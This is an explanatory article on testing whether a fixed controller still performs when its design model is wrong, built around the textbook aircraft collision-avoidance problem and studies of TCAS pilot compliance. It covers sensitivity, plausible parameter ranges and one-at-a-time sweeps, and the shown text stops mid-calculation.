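# Testing whether a controller still performs when its model is wrong

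## What a model-perturbation test asks

A model-perturbation test checks whether an automatic controller still performs well when the model used to design it is wrong. Engineers usually design a controller, or have a computer optimise one, using a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. No such model is exact. A robot may weigh more than its designers assumed, or a pilot may take longer to react. In the test, engineers keep the finished controller unchanged, alter the model by plausible amounts, and measure the controller's performance again.

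One example is a small aircraft collision-avoidance problem from the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022), specified in full on the companion page *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. An intruder aircraft approaches head-on at a constant closing speed. Once a second, the collision-avoidance system can advise its own aircraft to climb at 5 m/s, advise it to descend at 5 m/s, or stay silent. A collision occurs if the two aircraft are within 50 m of each other in altitude when they meet. The model assumes that the system's own aircraft can accelerate vertically at no more than 1 m/s².

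Suppose the system, optimised for that limit, flies on an aircraft that manages only 0.25 m/s². This aircraft and one that can reach the limit both start level, at the intruder's altitude, and receive a climb advisory 15 seconds before the encounter. In a simple kinematic calculation without random disturbances, the aircraft that can reach the limit is about 62 m above the intruder when they meet. The weaker one has climbed only 28 m, and collides. Advisories timed for the stronger aircraft may come too late for the weaker one, and the test measures how much this raises the collision probability.

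### Policies, rollouts and performance metrics

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the textbook introduces in its chapter *Exact Solution Methods*. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action. In the aircraft problem, the state consists of the altitude relative to the intruder, the vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time left until the encounter. The transition model includes the acceleration limit and a random vertical acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s², with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The reward is −1 for a collision and −0.01 for each change of advisory.

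A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action from the current state; control engineers would call it a controller. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. Dynamic programming finds one by solving the following equation for every state:

U\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) U\*(s′) ]

Here U\*(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s onwards, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. The maximisation uses the transition model T, so the limit of 1 m/s² affects which advisory is best in each state. The finished policy is a table of states and advisories that doesn't include this limit.

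A rollout is one simulated run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task. It produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions along the way. To judge the policy, the tester gives each trajectory a score f_traj(τ), for instance 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The textbook's chapter on testing, *Policy Validation*, then defines the performance metric as the expected score:

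f(π) = E[f_traj(τ)]

With the 0-or-1 score, this expectation is the collision probability. Other scores give metrics such as tracking error or the frequency of advisories. A tester who cares more about bad outcomes than average ones can replace the expectation with, for example, the mean of the worst 5% of scores.

The expectation runs over all the trajectories that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability:

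P(τ) = b(s₁) ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with aₜ = π(sₜ)

where b is the distribution of starting states. A perturbation replaces T with a different transition model T′. The policy π and the score f_traj stay the same, and so in the simplest case does b, but the probabilities of the trajectories change, and the metric changes with them. Take an aircraft in level flight that receives a climb advisory. Under the original model its vertical speed one second later is −1, 1 or 3 m/s. With the limit at 0.25 m/s², the possible speeds are −1.75, 0.25 and 2.25 m/s. After a single step, the two models already have no outcome in common.

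The advisories can change even under a fixed policy, because the policy reads the state every second. An aircraft that climbs more slowly passes through different states, where the table may contain different advisories. This feedback can offset part of a modelling error, which is one reason to run the policy in the changed model instead of guessing the effect from the size of the change.

Perturbations also differ from the random disturbances that a model already contains. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a common notation, F(s′ | s, a, ω), in which ω stands for uncertain physical parameters such as mass or friction. Methods of this kind typically keep ω constant during a run, whereas the random acceleration in the aircraft problem takes a new value every second. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*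 (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways to search for sequences of disturbances that make a system fail, with the system and its environment held fixed. Such a search finds failures that are possible under one model, but it would not reveal that the model's limit on the aircraft's acceleration was wrong.

### The planning model and the evaluation model

Engineers use the planning model to optimise or train the policy, then test the finished policy in the evaluation model, which can be much more detailed. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) used two such models in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. They were studying a new way to develop the logic of TCAS, the system that tells pilots of large transport aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their planning model drew the aircraft's accelerations from a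 Gaussian distribution. Their evaluation model was a far richer statistical model of encounters, derived from radar data.

A score from the planning model alone tends to be too good, because an optimiser gains from the model's mistakes as readily as from its correct parts. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a "simulation optimisation bias". Let θ be the adjustable parameters of a policy, ξ the physical parameters of the system, J(θ, ξ) the expected return, and Ĵₙ(θ) the average return over n sampled sets of physical parameters. Then

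E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

The first term is the optimiser's reported score, averaged over possible samples, and the second is the best score any policy can actually achieve. A policy can score well because it is good or because the sampled parameters happen to favour it, and picking the top score selects for both. This bias arises even when the parameter errors average to zero.

The planning model can also rank candidates in the wrong order. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026), researchers trained driving policies inside several simplified, learned models of a car, then moved them to a detailed driving simulator. A transformer network, one of the learned models, predicted the car's motion best and still ranked first when the researchers evaluated the policies inside the learned dynamics, but the ranking did not hold in the detailed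 simulator.

*Policy Validation* recommends a fairly simple planning model and an evaluation model as complex as its builders can justify. A detailed planning model contains more assumptions that may be false, and the optimiser can fit the policy to each of them. A simple model contains fewer, and optimising a policy with it takes less computation. According to the chapter, simpler planning models also often give policies that are more robust to changes in the evaluation model. Kochenderfer and colleagues left the choice of planning model to experiment, and would keep the Gaussian one if a more sophisticated model improved the policy only a little.

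A model can also be too simple. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two neural-network controllers to balance a pendulum on a moving cart. They trained one on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and the other on a linear model that left out viscous damping and some of the rotational energy. Both balanced the pendulum in simulation, and the one trained on the linear model did so even in the detailed model. On the physical pendulum, only the controller trained on the detailed model worked. The textbook's advice therefore seems safest for details that are doubtful or barely affect the task, and not for physics that the controller depends on.

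### Sensitivity and robustness

Sensitivity is how much the performance metric changes when an assumption changes. If θ now stands for a physical parameter and θ₀ for its nominal value, the value that the planning model gives it, a simple measure is

[ f(π; θ) − f(π; θ₀) ] / (θ − θ₀)

A policy π is robust over a set of parameter values Θ if its performance is acceptable for every θ in Θ. For a metric f where lower is better, this means f(π; θ) ≤ c for every θ in Θ, where c is the worst acceptable level. Calling a policy robust without stating Θ and c tells the reader very little.

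A policy can be sensitive to a change in the model and still be robust. If the change raises the collision probability tenfold, from one in ten million to one in a million, the policy still meets a requirement of one in a hundred thousand. By contrast, Xu and Tran's second controller followed much the same simulated paths in the linear and detailed models, and they judged the difference insignificant overall, but in the detailed model the cart swung slightly beyond 0.2 m from the centre of the track, the limit that defined failure during training. Applying that limit strictly would have flagged the controller before it reached the laboratory.

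Published robustness results often measure sensitivity. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025), for example, counts a method as more robust if its performance falls less than that of rival methods under the same change. Its own method did well by that standard, but performance still dropped 42.1% under the mildest change to the shape of the simulated body. Whether such a drop is tolerable depends on the application.

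A policy's sensitivity also depends on which assumption is wrong. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) tests a single policy that can fly many different drones because it receives a description of the drone as an input. The researchers changed the simulated drone without updating the description. The policy coped well with errors in mass and with moderate errors in how quickly the motors respond. Errors in the position and orientation of the motors hurt its performance more, because these directly affect the forces and torques the drone can produce.

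### Parametric and structural error

A model with a parametric error has the right form but a wrong number. For example, changing the acceleration limit from 1 to 0.25 makes the model describe the slower aircraft correctly. A model with a structural error leaves out or misdescribes a mechanism, so no choice of numbers makes it right.

A model can have a wrong parameter value or leave out a behaviour entirely, and pilots' responses to TCAS show both errors. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite a study by Kuchar and Drumm of TCAS data recorded in the Boston area between June 2005 and January 2006. TCAS assumes that a pilot responds within 5 seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, but only 13% of responses met that assumption. In 63% of cases, the pilot manoeuvred in the right direction but less promptly or less aggressively than assumed. A tester can represent those pilots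 with a longer delay or a weaker manoeuvre. In the remaining 24%, the pilot manoeuvred in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because the pilot had seen the other aircraft and decided that the advisory was unnecessary. If every pilot in the model obeys the advisory, changing the delay cannot reproduce these responses.

A sweep over parameters explores only the errors that the evaluation model can express. A tester could vary the response delay from 1 second to 30 and never simulate a pilot who manoeuvres opposite to the advisory. To cover that error, the tester has to add the missing mechanism to the model and can then vary its strength. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest a step in this direction for late responses. In each second after an advisory, the pilot begins to respond with probability p, so the average total delay is 1 + 1/p seconds, or 5 seconds when p = 0.25. Opposite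 manoeuvres would need a separate probability. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, later noted that safety can degrade when pilots do not respond exactly as advised, and built uncertain pilot responses into the planning model itself.

### Testing a policy and training a robust one

Researchers also use the word "robustness" when they train a policy to tolerate model errors. In domain randomisation, a common method, engineers train the policy on many versions of a simulator with varied parameters and maximise its average performance across them. Unlike training, a perturbation test measures the policy without changing it.

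*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies that decide how long a controller can wait before its next update, since longer waits reduce communication. It first tests finished policies with the simulated system's mass changed by 30% in either direction. On the cart-and-pole task with 30% less mass, the system stayed stable, but the average interval between updates fell by 37%, to 0.201 seconds. When the policies were trained with masses that varied by up to 40%, this sensitivity disappeared with almost no loss of nominal performance. The second result shows that training worked over the range it covered. Because the test range lies inside the training range, the result is weaker evidence about a mass error of 60%, or about an error in something other than mass. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by varying mass, inertia, friction and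 motor torque from half to one and a half times their nominal values, and by separating results within 20% of nominal from those further out.

### What the test is meant to support

In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed testing optimised collision-avoidance logic across a range of gradually varying models to see how inaccurate the planning model could be before performance suffered badly. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki took up the problem later that year in *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors*. According to *Policy Validation*, if performance on the relevant metrics holds up under plausible perturbations of the model, engineers can be more confident that the system will behave as planned once deployed.

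The inference depends on which perturbations are plausible, and simulation alone cannot establish that. Evidence about the real system must come partly from model validation, which is a separate exercise. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* defines validation as assessing whether a physical quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, with the tolerance set by the model's intended use.

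The tester first chooses the performance metrics and their acceptable levels, then lists the assumptions that could be wrong and a plausible range for each. Keeping the policy fixed, the tester measures performance at the nominal values, then varies the assumptions one at a time and then together, with enough rollouts to tell real changes from noise. The tester then searches the ranges for the worst case and compares the results with the real system. If the policy is too sensitive, the engineers change it and test the new version from the beginning.

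## Choosing which assumptions to vary and how far

A tester can find most of a model's assumptions by going through its mathematical parts in turn. The distribution of starting states, b, describes how each run begins. The transition model T covers the physical parameters, actuators, disturbances and the behaviour of everyone else in the scene. If the policy receives measurements instead of the true state, an observation model adds assumptions about the sensors. For each part, the tester asks where its numbers came from and what it leaves out.

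Besides the acceleration limit, T in the aircraft problem includes the assumptions that the aircraft begins to follow an advisory within the same second, that each random acceleration is independent of the one before, and that the closing speed never changes. The policy also receives the exact relative altitude, although real altimeters have errors.

Omitted mechanisms are harder to find, because inspecting the equations does not reveal them. Surveys of past failures help. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues differences between simulated and real robots. For example, motor torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under load and as the battery ages. Simulators rarely include the battery, so a simulated robot keeps torque that the real one loses. Motor firmware often contains filters and protective limits that the manufacturer does not disclose.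 Engineers also add safety features to the real robot, such as virtual walls that keep it inside an area, but leave them out of the simulation.

The table gives one example of each kind of assumption. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of assumption | Example in the planning model | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical parameter | A drone weighs 2.0 kg | Vary the mass from 1.8 to 2.6 kg, and the moment of inertia with it |
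| Actuator | The motors can always deliver full torque | Lower the maximum torque as the battery drains |
| Sensor | The altimeter reads the true altitude | Add an error that stays constant during a run, and a smaller one that changes every second |
| Delay | A command takes effect at once | Hold each command back for 1 to 5 time steps |
| Disturbance | Gusts are independent from one second to the next | Make each gust last several seconds, at the same average strength |
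| Other agents | The intruder flies straight at a constant speed | Let it start to climb, descend or turn 20 to 40 seconds before the encounter |
| People | The pilot follows every advisory after 5 seconds | Vary the delay, and let some pilots ignore the advisory |
| Starting conditions | The system's own aircraft starts in level flight | Start it in a climb or a descent |
| Mechanism left out | A robot arm is perfectly rigid | Add a joint that bends and vibrates |

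Few projects can vary every assumption on the list. It still helps to keep the full list and give a reason for each assumption left at its nominal value, so that a reader can tell an assumption the tester judged safe from one nobody thought of.

### Where a plausible range comes from

A range is plausible if the real system could take any value in it during service and a value outside it would surprise people who know the system. Varying every parameter by 20% in each direction often meets neither condition, because that range is far too wide for a mass that someone has weighed and probably too narrow for a friction coefficient.

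Component tolerances are the quickest source of ranges for these assumptions. According to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), the standards for TCAS and its optimised successor, ACAS Xa, require altimeter errors to stay within 135 feet at sea level and 285 feet at about 40,000 feet, with 99.7% probability. If the errors are normally distributed, these limits are three standard deviations, so the standard deviations are 45 and 95 feet. However, a worn or badly fitted part may not meet its tolerance. Official sources can also disagree. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2019) point out in *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)* that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses larger altimeter errors than the equipment standards do, with a different probability distribution.

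System identification gives ranges for parameters that engineers cannot measure directly. They record the real system's inputs and outputs, then adjust the model's parameters until the simulation reproduces the recording. Aljalbout and colleagues note that this method works for delays and control frequencies as well as masses and friction. The fit gives a best value for each parameter and an interval around it. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. A 95% posterior interval, from a Bayesian analysis, contains the parameter with 95% probability, given the data and the analyst's prior beliefs. Both kinds of interval depend on the model having the right form. If the model leaves out a flexible joint, the fit may compensate with a wrong friction value, and more data will only narrow the interval around that value.

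Fleet and maintenance records show how parameters drift over the years, which a bench test on a new motor can't show. Operating conditions also change. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers of TCAS relied on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s. As traffic grew denser, TCAS began issuing many unnecessary alerts. The range tested for each assumption should therefore cover the conditions the controller will meet over its service life.

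Where there are no data, the tester has to ask experts. It is useful to ask them for a range that they would be surprised to see the true value fall outside. Experts' intervals tend to be too narrow, so if several experts disagree, it's safer to keep the widest bounds than to average them.

### From repeated measurements to an interval

Pilots' reaction times make a good worked example. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites an analysis of 79 advisories that four European airlines recorded on board between 2002 and 2004. The mean delay after a first advisory was close to 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. We assume for simplicity that all 79 were first advisories.

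The standard error of the mean is 1.5/√79, or about 0.17 seconds, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean delay runs from 4.7 to 5.3 seconds. This range is too narrow for testing because it describes the average over all pilots, while each advisory reaches one pilot, whose delay may fall outside it. A tester who varied the delay only over this range would probably conclude that the delay hardly matters.

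The tester needs an interval that covers individual responses. A tolerance interval does this. It has the form

mean ± k × standard deviation

where k depends on the number of measurements, the share of the population that the interval should cover, and the confidence required. To cover 95% of responses with 95% confidence, based on 79 normally distributed measurements, k is about 2.27. The interval then runs from 1.6 to 8.4 seconds. With more data the confidence interval for the mean would shrink towards zero width, while the tolerance interval would settle at about 2.9 seconds either side of the mean, because pilots really do differ.

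The choice of interval affects the aircraft's calculated altitude at the encounter. A typical TCAS instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If both pilots have time to reach that rate, one who starts after 8.4 seconds will be about 78 feet lower at the encounter than one who starts after 5.3. The usual safety measure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

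The normal distribution is a doubtful assumption for reaction times, which usually have a long upper tail. The 2023 study instead simulated a fixed 2.5 seconds plus a random delay from a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail. The central 95% of those delays runs from about 3.2 to 8.9 seconds.

If engineers weigh one drone 50 times, they learn how repeatable the scale is, whereas weighing 50 drones once each shows how much the drones differ, with the scale's noise added. The narrow interval from weighing one drone is right only if the policy will run on that drone alone, and even then the engineers should allow for wear.

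### A range or a probability distribution

With a range Θ, the tester can hope to show that the policy is robust over Θ, however often each value occurs. With a probability distribution p(θ), the tester can calculate the average performance over the fleet, or the share of the fleet that meets the limit c:

∫ f(π; θ) p(θ) dθ  and  P( f(π; θ) ≤ c )

The two approaches can give opposite results for the same policy. Suppose 2% of aircraft have sluggish actuators and collide ten times as often as the rest. They raise the fleet's average collision probability by only 18%, which might be acceptable, but the policy would fail a test that required collisions to stay below five times the normal rate across the whole range of actuators.

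Assigning a probability distribution to a parameter requires evidence about how often each value occurs, and often there is none. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give the example of a car whose mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. They argue that a probabilistic treatment is unjustified without information about which masses are more likely. They call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that more measurements would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the natural variability that remains, such as gusts of wind.

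Testers often use a uniform distribution when they know only a parameter's range, but the same range can give different probabilities depending on which quantity they treat as uniform. In the pilot model from Kochenderfer and colleagues, if the chance p of starting to respond in each second lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the mean delay lies between 3 and 11 seconds. The chance that the mean delay exceeds 7 seconds is 17% if p is uniformly distributed, but 50% if the mean delay is uniformly distributed.

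Many tests need both random draws and a range of fixed values. Whether a pilot obeys an advisory varies from one encounter to the next, so the simulation can draw it at random. The probability of obeying isn't known exactly, so the tester can put a range on it and repeat the whole set of runs at several values in that range.

### Parameters that change together

Some parameters change together because they have a common cause. A parcel of mass m, attached at distance r from a drone's centre of mass, adds m to the mass and roughly mr² to the moment of inertia. If the tester varies mass and inertia separately, some simulated drones will be impossible to build. The controller may fail on those, and the engineers may spend time on a problem that can't occur.

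Varying assumptions independently can also hide a real problem. Suppose a cold battery weakens the motors and slows their response, and each effect is severe on 5% of flights. If a test samples the two effects independently, both will be severe on 0.25% of simulated flights. Because the cold causes both, the true figure could be up to 5%, or 20 times as high.

Sometimes the link is purely mathematical. Badings and colleagues describe an action that leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the first can't be lower than 0.6. They also note that efficient methods for such models usually treat the uncertainty in each state as independent of the uncertainty in other states. For the aircraft problem, this would allow an acceleration limit of 0.25 m/s² at one altitude and 1 m/s²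 at the next.

When several parameters change together because of a single cause, such as the parcel or the battery temperature, the cleanest approach is to vary that cause and calculate the parameters from it. If there is no single cause, the tester can sample from a joint distribution fitted to measurements of the parameters together.

### How pilots respond to collision advisories

For pilot response, the important link is between a parameter and the situation. The TCAS logic assumes that the pilot accelerates vertically at 0.25 g after the 5-second delay. A more realistic model might let each pilot comply with some fixed probability. Londner and Moss (2017) argued in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that even this can understate the risk, because compliance depends on the circumstances of the encounter.

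The study used radar recordings made around large US airports from 2008 to 2016, and selected 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. A pilot counted as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds, which is a lenient criterion when the advised rate is 1,500 feet per minute. The radars updated about every 4.6 seconds, too slowly to measure the pilot's delay or the aircraft's acceleration.

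They fitted a Bayesian network to these data, a graph in which arrows show which variables each variable depends on. Software searched for the arrows that best explained the data. Arrows could not run from later events to earlier ones, and each variable could have at most five direct influences. In the chosen network, compliance depended on five things: whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current vertical motion, whether the advisory was to climb or descend, whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways, the horizontal distance to the intruder, and the aircraft's vertical speed. The result is a lookup table with a compliance probability for each combination of these five values.

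Pilots complied with 56% of the advisories overall, with 77% of descend advisories but only 44% of climb advisories. Compliance fell to 29% when the advisory required reversing the aircraft's vertical motion, and to 7% when such a reversal came during a parallel approach. A reversal on a parallel approach nearly always requires a descending pilot to climb and abandon the landing, often with the other aircraft in sight.

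In the 2018 journal version of *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss measured how much this variation matters. They simulated nearly four million encounters from a separate statistical model of US airspace, weighting each by how often it would occur. The lookup table applied to about 20% of them by weight, but these carried 88% of the near-collision risk without TCAS. Compliance in this group averaged 66%, so they compared the lookup table with a model in which every pilot complies with probability 66%. They used the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. It was 21% higher with the lookup table when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did.

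A short calculation explains the direction of the difference when one aircraft has TCAS. Let q be the probability of a near collision if the pilot ignores the advisories, b the amount by which compliance reduces it, and r the probability of compliance. All three vary between encounters. The average risk is

E[q − rb] = E[q] − E[r] E[b] − Cov(r, b)

A model with constant compliance leaves out the last term. If pilots comply less often where compliance would help most, the covariance is negative and the true risk is higher than the constant model predicts. For example, two types of encounter might be equally common, one with b = 0.8 and r = 0.4 and the other with b = 0.1 and r = 0.9. Compliance would then prevent a near collision in 20.5% of encounters, but a model with a constant compliance of 0.65 would predict 29%.

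The formula is exact, but the 21% is less certain. Many of the recorded advisories came during routine operations. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of TCAS advisories occurred while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. The radar data also don't show whether the pilot could see the other aircraft. A pilot who ignores an unnecessary advisory might well obey a necessary one. The simulated encounters in which compliance mattered most were typically head-on, where the advisory was necessary. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch. If it is large, the lookup table makes the simulated pilots too unresponsive in the encounters that contribute most of the risk.

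Other sources give different compliance rates. In the European radar study cited by *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, pilots had not followed the advisory, or had moved the wrong way, 8 seconds after 27% of initial climb and descend advisories. Researchers estimated from a survey of 3,800 pilots that pilots do not follow about 11% of all advisories. In the US data, the noncompliance rate outside parallel approaches is 38%. The studies differ in their definitions and in the advisories they cover, but 11% to 38% seems a fair starting range. The US data cover 80,955 encounters, so the standard error of the overall compliance rate is below 0.2 percentage points, and nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the data describe the pilots and encounters that matter. A tester could shift all the probabilities in the lookup table up or down together, and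 separately vary how strongly they depend on the encounter.

### Changing the structure of the model

A test can cover a structural error by replacing a component of the model with a rival. The equipment standards use a normal distribution for altimeter errors, whereas ICAO uses a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails. For the same standard deviation, errors larger than four standard deviations are about 55 times as common under the Laplace distribution. A rival pilot model might let a pilot who ignored the first advisory follow a later one. There is rarely a sound way to assign probabilities to rival models, so it is natural to require the policy to pass under each of them.

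Another way is to add a mechanism. A delay needs only a queue that holds each command for a few time steps before the simulated machine receives it. For a flexible joint, the tester can pass the motor's output through a simple oscillator:

ÿ + 2ζωẏ + ω²y = ω²u

Here u is the motion that the motor commands, y is the motion that reaches the load, ω is the joint's natural frequency and ζ is its damping. When ω is very large, y follows u almost exactly and the joint is effectively rigid. The tester can lower ω step by step to see how much flexibility the policy tolerates. If recordings from the real machine exist, engineers can also train a neural network to correct the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues describe several such corrections, including one for the aerodynamic forces on a fast quadrotor. The tester can run the policy with and without the correction.

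A second simulator can show where the first one's simplifications affect the results. InCAS, an established European simulator for collision-avoidance systems, runs each encounter once, without random sensor errors. Stroeve and colleagues built CAVEAT to run each encounter many times with random sensor errors and pilot responses, and found that the average result could differ significantly from the single run. A 2023 study used CAVEAT to check the common shortcut of simulating without altimeter errors and then adjusting the final vertical separation for them. In encounters with turns but no changes in vertical speed, the shortcut gave a near-collision probability 5.3% too low for TCAS and 38.8% too low for ACAS Xa. The shortcut fails because a small altimeter error can change which advisories the system issues and put the aircraft on a very different path. *Stochastic dynamic agent-based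 modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems* (2025) reports that validation studies still consider sensor errors and pilot variability only to a limited extent.

Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence if they share assumptions. Two simulators with the same aircraft model or the same pilot model would share its errors. CAVEAT took its TCAS code from InCAS, but this is harmless because that code is the policy under test.

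### Setting the threshold before the runs

The tester should write down the metric, its worst acceptable level c, and the ranges and their sources before running any perturbed simulations. The level c can come from a safety requirement or from the system the new policy will replace. The tester should also set a rule in advance for handling random error in the estimates, such as passing the policy only if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval lies below c.

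The pilot data show how much freedom a tester has without such a record. Validation studies often calculate the near-collision probability as

P(R) = R × P(100%) + (1 − R) × P(0%)

where R is the compliance rate, P(100%) is the probability if both pilots always comply, and P(0%) is the probability if one of them never does. Suppose that a policy scores 0.002 and 0.05 on these two, and that the limit is 0.01. If pilots ignore 11% of advisories, as the survey suggests, the result is 0.007 and the policy passes. If they ignore 38%, as in the US radar data, the result is 0.020 and it fails. Both figures have a respectable source, so a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can defend either verdict.

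Trimming a range has the same effect. Suppose a policy meets its limit for pilot delays of up to 7 seconds and fails at 8. If the tester then decides that delays above 7 seconds are implausible, the policy becomes "robust over the plausible range", but almost any policy that works at the nominal delay would pass if its range were trimmed this way. Choosing the metric after seeing the results causes the same problem. If a bad policy has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent metrics by luck, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

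After the first runs, the tester can change a range only in response to new evidence about the real system, such as new measurements of pilots' delays. The tester should then report the results for both the old and new ranges.

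## Varying one assumption at a time: an aircraft collision-avoidance example

The simplest perturbation test is a one-at-a-time sweep. The tester freezes the policy, chooses one assumption, and steps it through a series of values in the evaluation model while every other assumption stays at its nominal value. The tester measures the performance metric at each value and plots it against the assumption. The plot should have a vertical line at the nominal value and a horizontal line at c, the worst acceptable level. If the curve stays on the acceptable side of c across the plausible range, the policy passes for that assumption.

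### Setting up the sweep

Freezing the policy means freezing everything that will be deployed with it, including filters, gains and software settings. *APEX* (2026), which tests a manipulation policy on a simulated robot arm, varied joint friction and then motor inertia while keeping the controller gains, reference motion and random seeds the same. Reusing the seeds gives each test the same random events, so less of the difference in results is due to chance.

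The inertia sweep ran from 0 to 0.30 kg·m², beyond the arm's typical range of 0.05 to 0.15. Testing outside that range shows how close the policy is to failing. The policy inserted a peg successfully in 80–90% of attempts across the sweep, while a baseline that directly replayed the reference motion succeeded in 20–23%. The baseline's success rate varied less, so a tester who compared only the variation would prefer it.

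Some failures don't show up in a single metric. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) swept friction, robot mass, cart mass and wheel damping, with 50 trials for each parameter. To pass, a policy needed a mean velocity error of at most 0.5 and a mean survival rate of at least 30%, which is a low bar for practical use. One rival policy stayed upright but could not push the cart properly, and only the velocity error revealed this. While sweeping one parameter, the researchers varied the others at random. The resulting curve shows the effect of one assumption averaged over the others, and it can differ from the curve produced by holding the others at their nominal values.

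The sweep needs intermediate values as well as the two ends of the range, because the risk can peak in the middle. *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems* describes a simulated encounter between two descending aircraft, both equipped with ACAS Xa. They passed 659 feet apart vertically with the standard pilot response and 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored every advisory, so testing only these two cases would have made the encounter look safe. When the same pilot responded slowly, however, there was a near mid-air collision. The slow pilot had only just begun to follow the first advisory when the system reversed it, and by then the other aircraft was already climbing.

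### Two ways to calculate each point

If the evaluation model has a finite number of states, the tester can calculate the collision probability exactly by dynamic programming. Let F_k(s) be the probability of a collision when the aircraft is in state s with k seconds left. With no time left, F₀(s) is 1 if the aircraft are within 50 m of each other in altitude and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there,

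F_k(s) = Σₛ′ T′(s′ | s, π(s)) F_{k−1}(s′)

where T′ is the perturbed transition model. The equation resembles the one for finding an optimal policy, but it has no maximisation, because the policy π has already fixed the action in each state.

Suppose that, in the textbook's aircraft problem, the aircraft is 45.5 m above the intruder and climbing at 2 m/s, with a climb advisory active and two seconds left. After one second it is 47.5 m above the intruder, and its vertical speed has risen by the acceleration limit and changed by a random −2, 0 or 2 m/s. With the limit at 1 m/s², the new speed is 1, 3 or 5 m/s, so the aircraft ends up 48.5, 50.5 or 52.5 m above the intruder. Only the lowest of these counts as a collision, so the collision probability is 25%. With the limit at 0.25 m/s², the final heights are 47.75, 49.75 and 51.75 m. The lower two count as collisions, so the probability rises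 to 75%. The computer repeats this calculation for every state with two seconds left, then uses the results for the states with three seconds left, and so on back to the start.

The overall collision probability is the average of these values over the starting states, weighted by the distribution b. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used this method on collision-avoidance logic with 8.7 million states and calculated the near-collision probability from every state in eight seconds on a single processor. They estimated that simulation would take 17 years, even at one minute per state.

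"Exact" here means exact for the discrete model. If the altitude is continuous, the tester must divide it into a grid and interpolate between the points, which adds some error. The method also becomes impractical when the evaluation model has too many variables for a grid, or when it is a simulator that produces trajectories without their probabilities.

Averaging the scores of many rollouts works with any simulator, but the estimate has random error, which is worst for rare events. *Policy Validation* gives an example in which 10,000 rollouts of the optimal aircraft policy produced three collisions. The estimated collision probability is 3 in 10,000, with a standard error of 1.7 in 10,000. If the next point of a sweep produced six collisions, the risk would appear to double, but the difference between the two estimates would be only about one standard error of that difference and could easily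 be chance.

The two methods complement each other. Exact evaluation on a coarse model can cover many parameter values and every starting state, and rollouts in a detailed simulator can then check the values that look dangerous.

### The acceleration limit

In the textbook's own sweep, the policy comes from a planning model with an acceleration limit of 1 m/s², and the evaluation model's limit runs from near 0 to 2 m/s². The chapter plots the resulting collision probability on a logarithmic scale. At 0.25 m/s² the policy performs poorly in some states, because the aircraft takes longer to reach the advised vertical speed. At 1.25 m/s² it is only a little safer than at 1 m/s².

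A short calculation accounts for this asymmetry. Take an aircraft in level flight that must climb a height d at a target speed v, with acceleration a. It needs v/a seconds to reach the target speed and covers v²/(2a) metres in that time. It flies the remaining distance at speed v. The total time is

d/v + v/(2a)

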